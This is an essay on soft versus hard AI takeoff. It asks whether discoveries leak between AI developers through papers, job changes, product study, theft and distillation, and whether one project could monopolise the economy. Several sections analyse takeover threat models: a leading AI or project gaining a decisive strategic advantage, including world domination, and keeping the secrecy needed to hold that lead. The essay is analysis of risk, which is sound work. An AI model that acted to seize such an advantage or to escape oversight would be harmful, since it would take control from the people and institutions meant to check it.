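# Soft and hard AI takeoff: do discoveries leak between developers, and could one project monopolise the economy?

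## What soft and hard takeoff mean, and where leaks enter the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has seen one, and writers disagree about how long it would last and who would hold the resulting capability. In a soft takeoff, progress is gradual and shared among many projects. In a hard takeoff, it is rapid, and one project, or one AI, pulls far ahead of everyone else.

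Both pictures rest on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI systems. The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter successor, which could build a smarter one still. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a long exchange between an economist and an AI theorist, is mostly about a version in which the whole loop runs inside one machine, but Good's reasoning doesn't require that. Suppose fifty firms each had AI systems doing research. If each firm's results reached the others within weeks, all fifty would go through an intelligence explosion together and come out roughly level. If each firm's results stayed private, the firm with the best start might leave the rest behind.

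The size of the gap between the leader (the most advanced project at a given time) and its followers (the projects behind it) also matters. In the extreme case, the leader has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to permit complete world domination. This differs from a monopoly over the economy. A company could sell most of what the world buys and still be subject to courts and armies, and a government with a much smaller share of world output might use a lead in weapons to achieve domination. Both outcomes need a large gap, so anything that closes it makes both less likely.

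### Speed and locality

"Soft" and "hard" can describe both how fast capability rises and locality, which is how far progress concentrates in one project, whatever its speed. Some definitions cover only speed. *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia-style entry last edited in December 2024, defines a soft takeoff only by its length, as an AGI improving itself over years or decades. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), includes both speed and locality. In his definitions, a hard takeoff is a single computer or group of computers rapidly becoming superintelligent on its own, and a soft takeoff is a whole society changing in a distributed and continuous way. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen usages, which its author compiled after asking people what they meant by "slow" or "fast" and repeatedly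 getting unexpected answers.

The two best-known definitions of takeoff both measure speed. Bostrom measures the time from roughly human-level AI to a system far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. He calls the transition fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 2.8 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves growth at nearly seven times the present rate. Neither definition measures how many projects take part.

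All four combinations of speed and locality are possible, and somebody has described each of them.

The classic hard takeoff is fast and local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a version in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture, and apply it to the system itself.

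The economist Robin Hanson expects something close to a fast and widespread takeoff. He thinks whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a scanned human brain, will drive the next jump in growth and could make the economy double in months. Asked why an emulation running at twenty times human speed would not put its owner far ahead, he answered that if every team can run emulations at that speed, and none can do so much more cheaply than the others, the whole economy speeds up and no team gains on the rest.

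A takeoff could be both slow and local if a government took over AI research in the style of the Manhattan Project, closed it to outsiders, and improved its systems by small steps for fifteen years. Tomasik raises a case of this kind as an exception to his own forecast. The word "soft" tends to obscure this possibility. Gradual progress does not help rivals keep up if they cannot see or reproduce any of it.

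The Industrial Revolution was slow and widespread. According to Hanson, Edinburgh and northern Europe gained from industrialising early, but they needed each other's goods, other places copied them, and no city took over the world.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had their main argument in late 2008, in posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Yudkowsky stated his position on 1 December. He expected a fast, local increase in capability, taking weeks or hours and leaving the AI far smarter than anything else around. Unlike most critics, who Yudkowsky said objected to the speed, Hanson objected to the locality.

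Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff starts with an AI rewriting the algorithms it thinks with. He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a bond worth 1 pays interest at rate *m*, an investor who spends the interest each year has received *m·t* after *t* years, so the total grows linearly. An investor who reinvests it owns a sum *y* that grows in proportion to itself, *dy/dt = m·y*, which gives exponential growth, *y = e^(mt)*. Human brains have stayed much the same, but they already produce roughly exponential progress by working on a growing stock of knowledge. An AI that improves the researcher as well as the knowledge adds another feedback loop, and Yudkowsky thought the result would either fizzle or run away, with only a narrow range of cases in between. He also compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more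 neutrons but grows by itself at 1.0006.

A threshold like that would make takeoff local as well as fast. If two projects had nearly identical systems but only one had crossed the threshold, that one could be too far ahead to catch before the other had copied the small change that made the difference.

Hanson had opened the exchange in November with a story about a tool company that keeps its improvements to itself until it can take over the world. A few days later he listed the factors, including leaks, that determine how far the best firm in a round of competition outdoes its rivals. A leak here is any transfer of a project's private knowledge to a rival, intended or not. The more competitors can learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it and the smaller the gap between them. Shared standards also narrow the gap, because a firm can use what it learns only if its own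 product is similar enough. Other factors widen it, such as past wins that make the next win easier, or quality that depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones.

Hanson then applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the first adopters and the rest. He attributes the change mainly to information leaking more easily. The trend is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of events with very different mechanisms, and Hanson later called such history a useful but weak guide.

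Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added others, including how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He said he focused mostly on these two and on cumulative advantage. So the two men agreed quite early about which variables matter, but they disagreed about how large those variables are when the competitor is an AI that works on itself.

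Yudkowsky was more flexible about how fast the takeoff would be than about whether it would be local. On 11 December he wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, about 10^17 in two years and about 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years may be hard but "is hardly unheard-of". The local outcome therefore depends on secrecy if the takeoff lasts years, but not if it lasts a weekend.

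Hanson and Yudkowsky debated locality in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured the motion 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it 33 to 32 afterwards, with twenty fewer people holding an opinion. Hanson put little weight on his win, since contrarians usually win such debates.

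A few days after that evening's debate, Hanson wrote that the disagreement depended on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If there are a few enormous ones, a single team might find one and use it to find the next. If capability comes from thousands of small improvements and a great deal of accumulated content, as Hanson believes, no team will hold more than a small part of it, and each will depend on what leaks from the others. Yudkowsky described the disagreement in much the same way in his closing remarks. He expected somebody to build a first working prototype with a large advantage, rather than an industry advancing through incremental improvements that leak out of particular organizations.

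### Christiano and Tomasik

Christiano took the gradualist side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky went through line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, and that this weaker AI would itself transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Very powerful AI would then arrive in a world that somewhat weaker AI had already changed. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

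Yudkowsky grants the first premise in a sense and rejects the second. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. He argues that a system with nineteen of the twenty necessary ideas may have less than 95 percent of the ability, and that a system with 95 percent of the ability may have less than a tenth of the effect. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's design but none of our technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness and would not leave a cheap, large improvement unused for long. That seems a fair answer to the chimpanzee example, but it answers the nuclear pile example less well, because the pile's builders wanted the effect from the start and there was a threshold anyway.

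Continuous progress does not by itself keep one project from getting far ahead, though the Astral Codex Ten essay more or less assumes that it does. In the essay, ordinary political and economic competition decides the outcome of a slow takeoff, with no single point of control, while a fast takeoff gives complete control to whoever has the first AI. But Christiano's premise is only that a slightly weaker system exists, and that system could be the leader's own earlier model. For there to be many comparable projects, someone other than the leader must have the slightly weaker system and keep getting the next one. That could happen through independent effort or through leaks.

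Tomasik makes the missing claim directly. He leaned towards Yudkowsky's view until early 2014, when a friend argued that computing power would hold AI back, and that advances would come slowly and spread through society instead of staying with a single team. He came to think this quite likely, because science is gradual and almost all AI innovations so far had come in tiny steps. This is thin evidence for diffusion. Small steps make it less likely that one discovery decides everything, but they do not by themselves spread discoveries between laboratories. Tomasik also recognises that diffusion could stop, and cites the Manhattan Project to make this point.

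### The argument from leaks

Hanson's and Tomasik's positions together suggest an argument that neither of them states in quite this form:

1. Discoveries leak from the project that makes them to its rivals.
2. Leaks are fast relative to the takeoff.
3. Leaks continue when AI does the research.
4. Therefore no project gets far enough ahead to monopolise the economy.

The second premise concerns a ratio, and a small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose followers learn everything the leader knows after six months, and make no discoveries of their own. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is always 2^(6/24), or about 1.19 times, as capable as its followers. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 2^6, or 64 times, as capable. Secrecy is the same in both cases, so the larger lead comes entirely from faster growth. This is how speed and locality are connected, and it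 explains why people who disagree about one so often disagree about the other.

Yudkowsky rejects the second premise for a takeoff of weeks. For a takeoff of two years he also needs to weaken the first, which he does with his remark about security. He rejects the third premise too. In 2008 he observed that AI programs with different architectures shared almost no learned content, and he concluded that an AI's improvements to itself would mostly stay with that AI, because changing one's own source code is far easier than selling the change to a mind built on other code. Hanson, who expects AIs to trade parts and skills much as firms do, accepts all three premises. So does Tomasik, except in the case of state secrecy. Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff supports the second premise, and the one-in-three chance he gives a fast one is roughly how much he doubts that premise. The first premise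 can also be challenged without disputing the speed of the takeoff. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has modelled a leader that uses its discoveries internally and neither publishes them nor sells them in a form that rivals can copy.

Someone who grants all three premises can still reject the conclusion, because a small lead might be enough. At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Carl Shulman, who suggested that a firm whose emulations ran 10 percent faster than anyone else's would soon have the whole market, since every customer would prefer them. Hanson disagreed, arguing that products differ in many ways and a 10 percent edge in one of them is rarely worth much. Yudkowsky had himself mentioned a study which found that productivity varied fivefold between factories and that the less efficient ones still took ten years to go out of business. He conceded the point for real life,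 "but only because the market is inefficient."

The premises also don't rule out power becoming concentrated later. Tomasik expects AI systems to balance one another for a while, but he thinks a single dominant power is plausible in the long run. He reasons that a ruler who can reprogram its servants has no rebellion to fear, so power would tend to stay centralised once it became so.

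## Knowledge that moves through papers, conferences and changes of job

How far ahead a leading developer can get depends on how long its discoveries stay private. Economists have tried to measure that time in ordinary industries, and their estimates vary with what they count as a rival knowing about a discovery. A rival usually hears that a product exists before it understands how the product works, and it may understand the product for years before it can make one.

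### What each channel carries

At a minimum, a rival can learn that something is possible. This is valuable because a research manager who knows that a problem has a solution can stop hedging and assign people to it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, and showed that its scores rose as it spent more computing power on the reasoning. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind with similar scores. OpenAI's announcement removed most of the doubt about whether the approach was worth funding, though it is hard to say how much this helped DeepSeek, which may already have been pursuing the idea.

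Methods also spread through papers and conference talks. In 2017 a group at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which uses that design. A discovery like this spreads easily through papers because it takes a few pages to explain, and any laboratory with enough computing power can try it.

A paper leaves out much of what its authors know. They describe the experiment that worked but rarely the ones that failed, and they may not realise which of their habits a newcomer would need to copy. Economists call this unwritten, practical knowledge tacit. In an AI laboratory it includes which promising ideas stopped working at larger scale, how to recognise early that a training run on thousands of chips is going wrong, and which published tricks are not worth the trouble. Some of this knowledge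 spreads through conversation at conferences, but most of it moves when people change jobs.

Older industries have the same problem. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield reports that about one in seven of the new products he studied cost a rival at least as much to imitate as the original had cost to develop, even though the imitations were no better. In a substantial share of these cases, the innovator had better know-how, gained from long experience with related products and not revealed in its patents.

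### How quickly rivals find out

In 1985 Mansfield noted that nobody had systematically studied how fast industrial information reaches rivals, so he collected data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of what a new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year. These figures are rough because no firm can see everything its rivals know, but they fit badly with the idea that companies routinely keep important secrets for five years.

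Even after a firm learns how a rival's product works, copying it takes time and money. In separate research, Mansfield and his colleagues asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. Rivals had already legally imitated 34 of them, and the innovators estimated the cost and time needed to imitate the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original development and took about 70 percent as long, counting from the imitator's first applied research to its product launch. The time varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator had taken.

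Together, the two sets of figures give a rough idea of the lead a firm could expect. If a product takes three years to develop, an imitator needs about 2.1 years. An imitator that starts when it hears of the decision to develop the product, 12 to 18 months into development, finishes one to seven months behind. If it waits for the details, a year after the launch, it finishes about three years behind. The shorter lag is probably too optimistic, because most of Mansfield's imitators could take apart a finished product, and one that started before the launch could not. But the comparison shows why early hints matter even when they contain no technical information.

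Patents slowed imitators less than one might expect. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and the firms' median estimate was that a patent raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent. Two of the unpatented products would have been cheaper to imitate if patented, because the application would have disclosed what the firm had kept secret. Mansfield expected industries to be less concentrated where imitation is cheap, and his limited data fit that expectation. This is the closest his work comes to the question of monopoly, and it supports Hanson's view.

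Published science spreads somewhat faster than technology. Scientists get credit for publishing first, while engineers in companies often have reason to keep quiet. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the delay by the most common gap between a paper and the later work that cites it. Between firms, the gap was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, measured in the same companies. Both figures include the time the second firm spent doing its own research and writing it up, so the knowledge must have arrived a good deal earlier. AI researchers also post most papers online before any journal reviews them, which shortens the delay further. The comparison between science and technology is therefore more useful here than the absolute numbers.

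These lags would matter far more in a takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considers a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that leaks would not speed up nearly as much, because people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet, though he says he isn't particularly confident about this. He also thinks a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. A project would need a lead of only three years to have the same advantage at ten times the speed, and less than four months at a hundred times.

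If secrets last 12 to 18 months, as Mansfield's survey suggests, then at ten times the historical speed of progress the leader is 10 to 15 industrial-era years ahead, well short of thirty. The lead reaches thirty years at somewhere between 20 and 30 times the historical speed. Leaks at the ordinary human rate would therefore keep the lead below thirty years at the slow end of Kokotajlo's range, but not over most of the rest. The calculation assumes that followers discover nothing for themselves, and the thirty-year threshold is a guess from military history. It also leaves out the time a follower needs to use what it learns. If the follower has AI researchers too, they should shorten that time, but not the wait for somebody to talk or change jobs.

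### Job-hopping in Silicon Valley

If the most valuable knowledge spreads when people change jobs, discoveries should spread quickly in a region where people move often. AnnaLee Saxenian made this argument about Silicon Valley by comparing it with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. She described Silicon Valley as a loose network of firms whose engineers moved and talked freely, and Route 128 as a smaller number of self-contained companies whose engineers tended to stay.

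A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. A company can find out where a former engineer works but rarely what she tells her new colleagues, so employers value non-competes because a promise of confidentiality is hard to police. California has long refused to enforce most non-competes, while Massachusetts enforced reasonable ones. According to Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, the law professor Ronald Gilson was the first to suggest, in 1999, that California's ban helped cause Silicon Valley's rise.

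The comparison with Boston is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. People also changed jobs and founded spin-offs around Route 128 while its minicomputer makers were thriving. The personal computer then destroyed the market for minicomputers, which would have hurt Boston with or without non-competes. The Boston area later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology while non-competes were still in force.

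Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2005), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, tested whether college-educated men in the computer industry change jobs more often there than elsewhere. *In Silicon Valley Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation*, an article about their work, reports that an average of 2.41 percent of the men changed jobs each month from 1994 to 2001, and that being in Silicon Valley added 0.8 percentage points. The economists call this 40 percent above the sample average, though 0.8 is about a third of 2.41.

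They found similar rates in California's other computer clusters, where the same law applies, which fits Gilson's explanation. But the law also covers Californians outside the computer industry, who changed employers no more often than people elsewhere. One explanation is that computer firms build products from standard, interchangeable parts, so an engineer's skills are useful to the next employer straight away. The economists warned that they had no direct evidence that the law was responsible. For AI, the explanation from standard parts may matter more than the legal one. The main laboratories train variants of the same transformer design on similar chips, and a researcher who moves between them can be useful within weeks. Hanson listed shared standards among the things that narrow a leader's advantage, and they do so partly by making researchers' skills easier to transfer.

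Job-hopping can also help the leader. Fallick and colleagues point out that it moves people towards the firms with the best innovations. If every ambitious engineer wants to work for whoever is ahead, free movement carries knowledge to the leader as well as away from it, and could either widen or narrow the gap with followers. Studies that count moves without recording where people go cannot show which happens.

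### Michigan's accidental experiment

California may differ from other states in ways besides its law, so a change of law within Michigan offers a better test. A 1905 statute made non-competes void there until the legislature repealed it in 1985 as part of a wider antitrust reform, apparently by mistake. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mention non-competes, and a Michigan employment lawyer later recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language."

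Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used the mistake to test whether non-competes keep inventors in place. They identified 98,468 inventors who had filed patents before the change, either in Michigan or in ten other states that they classed as not enforcing non-competes, and followed them through 372,908 patents. They counted a change of job when two successive patents by the same inventor belonged to different employers. They then compared the change in mobility in Michigan with that in the other states over the same period, because inventors were moving more often nearly everywhere and a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed the effect. Mobility in Michigan fell relative to the other states, though not in absolute terms.

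In that version of the study, enforcement cut job changes by 19.8 percent among inventors outside the car industry. Marx and Fleming, describing the published version, give a fall of 8.1 percent. They add that inventors with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employer, presumably because a specialist's most obvious next employer is a competitor. The two estimates are far enough apart that neither should be relied on heavily. Patent data also miss any job that did not lead to a patent, and courts in several of the comparison states, including Connecticut and Washington, did enforce reasonable non-competes. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and research on pay points the same way. University of Michigan's *Locked in* describes a study of technology workers in census data, which estimated that if a state like California enforced non-competes as strictly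 as Florida does, their earnings would be 2.5 to 3.5 percent lower and their mobility would also fall.

None of these figures measures knowledge, since people can change jobs without taking secrets with them, and secrets can also spread in other ways. Marx and Fleming report a more direct finding by Marx and Jasjit Singh, that knowledge spreads less where employers can enforce non-competes. They also describe 52 interviews that Marx conducted with patent holders in automatic speech recognition, a branch of AI. A quarter of those who had signed non-competes and then changed jobs left the field. No former employer had sued them, but they had read the contract and assumed the worst.

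A new hire's expertise may owe little to their previous employer. One interviewee, who had a doctorate and twenty years in speech recognition, reckoned that the employer now restricting her had added perhaps 2 percent to what she knew. A rival that hired her would mostly gain expertise that never belonged to that employer. The same must be true of many senior AI researchers, although what they learned in their last job may be what a rival most wants.

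### Britain's machines and artisans

Britain once tried to stop this kind of movement across a whole economy. In the eighteenth century Parliament forbade artisans to leave the country to practise their trades, and it later banned the export of textile machinery. It lifted the restriction on artisans in 1824 and the ban on machinery in 1843. As Kokotajlo recalls the story, spies and entrepreneurs were getting blueprints and expertise past customs officials long before then.

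The best-known emigrant is Samuel Slater, who served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. He memorised the design and sailed to the United States in 1789. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought similar machines and had some idea of what they should do, but he lacked someone who had run them, and nobody there could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton.

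The ban therefore failed, but slowly. Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, and about twenty years passed before a working copy was running in America. War and distance must account for part of the delay. In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, a twenty-year lead makes the leader about 50 percent richer, which is no threat to the world. During a period of much faster growth, the same delay would give the leader a much larger advantage, which could be a threat. The British case is good evidence that knowledge eventually escapes, but much weaker evidence that it escapes before the leader gains a dangerous advantage.

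### Is one company less leaky than an economy?

Kokotajlo thinks a modern project could do better than Britain did, because "entire economies are a lot more leaky than AI projects." This seems right at first, since thousands of British mills used the new machines, and each had workers who understood them and visitors who could see them. An AI company can keep its most important methods on its own computers and decide which employees may see them.

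How fast a secret leaks through changes of job depends on how many people know it, how often they leave for a rival, and how much of it each leaver can reproduce. Far fewer people know an AI company's secrets than knew Britain's spinning methods, but they leave for rivals more often. A Derbyshire spinner who wanted to sell his knowledge had to break the law and cross an ocean, while a researcher in San Francisco can join a rival for a large rise in pay without moving house.

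Limiting how many people know about a discovery protects it far more than an employment law that makes people change jobs a fifth or a third less often. If ten researchers understand a discovery and each changes jobs at the Silicon Valley rate in the data from Fallick and colleagues, about 3.2 percent a month, the chance that all ten are still there a year later is about 2 percent. At the whole sample's average rate of 2.41 percent, the chance rises only to 5 percent. If only two people know about the discovery, the chance that both stay is 46 percent, even at the Silicon Valley rate.

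The danger is in some ways smaller than these numbers suggest, because not everyone who leaves goes to a competitor, and people on a winning project with valuable shares may be unusually reluctant to leave. Over two months, there is also about an even chance that all ten researchers stay, so a company that could never keep a secret for three years might well keep one through a short takeoff.

Kokotajlo's own account of AI research creates a difficulty for him, though. He says a coalition of followers against the leader would find it hard to organise the sharing of AI research, because progress depends on rare, talented individuals who talk face to face. If so, much of the leader's advantage lies in what a few people know, and a rival could try to hire them. Hiring a few people would help a rival less if progress came from thousands of minor contributions. He could answer that a company can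 watch over a few people more easily than a few thousand and pay them enough to stay, but each of them would also be worth more to a rival.

His claim seems plausible for a project run like a secret military programme, with vetted staff, strict limits on who knows what and government backing, but doubtful for an AI company that hires in the ordinary Californian labour market and lets its researchers discuss each other's work.

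### Publication, hiring and lawsuits among AI developers

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition: they keep reading public research but stop publishing their own best results. The industry has moved some way in this direction. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. DeepSeek, by contrast, published how it trained R1 and let anyone download the model. When followers publish more than the leader, the knowledge in papers flows mainly to the leader, which a count of all AI papers would not show.

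Hiring has partly made up for the papers that no longer appear. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory, and Microsoft hired several senior engineers from Google DeepMind. Some pay packages in this competition run to many millions of dollars, so employers evidently expect to gain a great deal from a single person. That isn't evidence that any particular method changed hands, because an employer might pay the same for somebody's judgement about what to try next. Such judgement would help it compete without revealing anything about the leader's systems. Outsiders could identify a leak only if they knew that the new employer had adopted a technique after the hire that it had not been working on before, and companies have strong reasons not to publish that.

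Non-competes could slow the spread of knowledge through job changes, but state law leaves them with little effect in California, where many of the leading laboratories are based. They have more force elsewhere. In a survey of 1,029 engineers that Marx and Fleming cite, a typical non-compete lasted one or two years. They also mention Vic Gundotra, a Microsoft executive who left for Google and agreed not to start work there for a year. A year's wait hardly affects what a person knows about managing software teams, but it does much more damage to knowledge about the current best way to train a language model. If AI research ran ten times faster than it does now, someone who sat out a year would return as far behind as someone who sat out ten years today. Enforceable non-competes might therefore do little to stop leaks in a slow takeoff, but almost completely stop leaks through job changes in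 a fast one.

Trade-secret law lets people take their skills to a new employer but forbids them to take the old employer's confidential information. Courts have to distinguish the two, which can be hard, as a dispute over self-driving cars shows. In 2017 Google sued Uber, alleging that one of Google's lead engineers had taken its technology before he left to found a start-up, which Uber bought for $680 million. While the case was pending, the judge ordered the engineer to stop working on the disputed technology, and Uber later fired him. The companies settled for $245 million soon after the trial began.

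Because the companies settled, the trial never established how much of Google's technology Uber had used. But the case shows that a lawsuit can reduce the value of a hire long before a verdict. Uber had paid for an engineer's knowledge and then could not put him to work on the project he knew most about. However, a trade-secret suit needs evidence, usually copied files. A researcher who remembers that an approach failed, and quietly steers a new employer away from it, leaves no such evidence.

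### What a recruit cannot bring

A new recruit arrives without the old employer's computers, data or code. How much this matters depends on which part of a discovery used the most resources. Suppose a laboratory uses three units of computing power on experiments for every unit it uses on the final training run. A recruit who remembers exactly which experiments mattered could save the new employer most of the first three units. The employer would still need the fourth unit and a cluster large enough for the final run. Mansfield's imitators, who saved about a third of the original cost on average, seem to have been in a similar position. Much of their spending went on plant, equipment and starting production, and knowing the answer does not remove those expenses.

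It is harder to say how easily code and data move between developers. An experienced engineer can rewrite a program from memory, perhaps better the second time, but a large laboratory's training software contains years of small corrections that no single person remembers. Nobody can rebuild data from a company's own customers from memory. The atomic bomb is an extreme example of the same problem. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. Even with good information, it had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

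Followers differ greatly in how much they can do with what they learn. Mansfield reports that firms that spend heavily on research tend to adopt others' technology quickly, and that the same is true of countries. His explanation is that research also helps a firm judge and adapt its rivals' work. An AI company with a large cluster and a strong research team might need only a hint from a new colleague, while a university group that hired the same person and heard everything could still be unable to run the experiment. Researchers know this, and access to computing power is one of the things they ask for when choosing where to work. Changes of job are therefore likely to keep a handful of well-equipped companies close to one another while doing little for anyone else.

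## Knowledge that moves through products, copying, theft and rediscovery

A company that published nothing and never lost an employee would still give away some of its knowledge, because rivals can buy its product and study it, or train their own model on its answers. Someone might also steal the model itself. A rival that learns nothing from the leader may still make the same discovery a year or two later.

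### Studying a finished product

IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981 and built it almost entirely from parts that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, a small program that connects the hardware to the operating system. At the start-up Compaq, one group of engineers wrote down everything the BIOS did, and another group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program that did the same things. Compaq announced a compatible machine in November 1982, fifteen months after IBM's launch. Copyright covered IBM's code but not what the code did, so IBM could do little to stop this. By the end of the decade, it had lost control of the market.

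Patents might not have helped much either. In the 1981 study by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner that produced the average figure for the cost of imitation, firms estimated that a patent raised that cost by about 30 percent in drugs but only about 7 percent in electronics. A rival drug maker needs the same molecule or something very close to it, whereas an electronics firm can usually design around a patent. AI looks more like electronics, because developers know many ways to build networks with similar abilities.

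A language model is harder to reverse-engineer than a PC, though. Most customers of the leading companies never get a copy of the model. Their software sends text to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. A rival can find out what the model does well and guess its size from its speed and price, but can't see how the developer trained it. Physical products reveal more. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining a chip, phone or robot and taking it apart.

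Developers can sometimes reproduce a discovery from a demonstration and a few hints. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little computing power can compete, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. It probably helped that the team could measure its progress by checking each attempt against proteins whose shapes other scientists had already measured.

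A follower that learns a method still needs time and computing power to apply it. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so what they can learn from the leaders probably doesn't answer the difficult questions.

### How distillation works

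Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, copies behaviour without revealing the method behind it. The follower chooses a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and collects prompts that exercise it. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the Olmo open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. The follower sends the prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. It discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

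The training itself is ordinary next-word prediction. If *x* is a prompt and *y₁, y₂, …, yₙ* are the words or word fragments (tokens) of the teacher's answer, the follower adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

*L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

Here *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The sum is large when the student assigns the teacher's answer a low probability. After training on enough examples, the student produces answers similar to the teacher's on new prompts.

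Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced a more informative version of distillation in 2015, in which the student model trains on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the student learns all three numbers. An API customer normally sees only the token the teacher picked, so Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers to call the commercial practice "training on synthetic data".

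Distillation can be very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000, and even 100 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million.

### What the student does not get

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train a small model on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, and at first it seemed to behave much like the original. Later that year a group at Berkeley tested such models more carefully. The models had picked up the original's style, and human raters liked their answers, but they had closed little of the gap with the original on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

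Developers now distill with far more data, including reasoning, but a small student still performs much worse than its teacher. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. In figures Epoch AI collected, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent after distillation from R1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and the two students scored 62.1 and 33.8 percent.

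The student also misses much of what comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lambert notes that the attempts must come from the model being trained, and that generating them takes most of the computing power. A follower can use distilled answers to get its model started, but it has to build its own training environments and pay for its own reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more to the final result. Beren (2026) takes a similar view in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, calling data from frontier models a fantastic starting point for reasoning but far from the main reason for Chinese laboratories' progress.

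Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction is three- to fivefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power competes as if it had 30 to 50 percent. Some of the evidence is about savings in data and some is about smaller models, so the estimate could easily be wrong. The reduction also varies by task, and Epoch AI found far larger savings in mathematics than in science questions.

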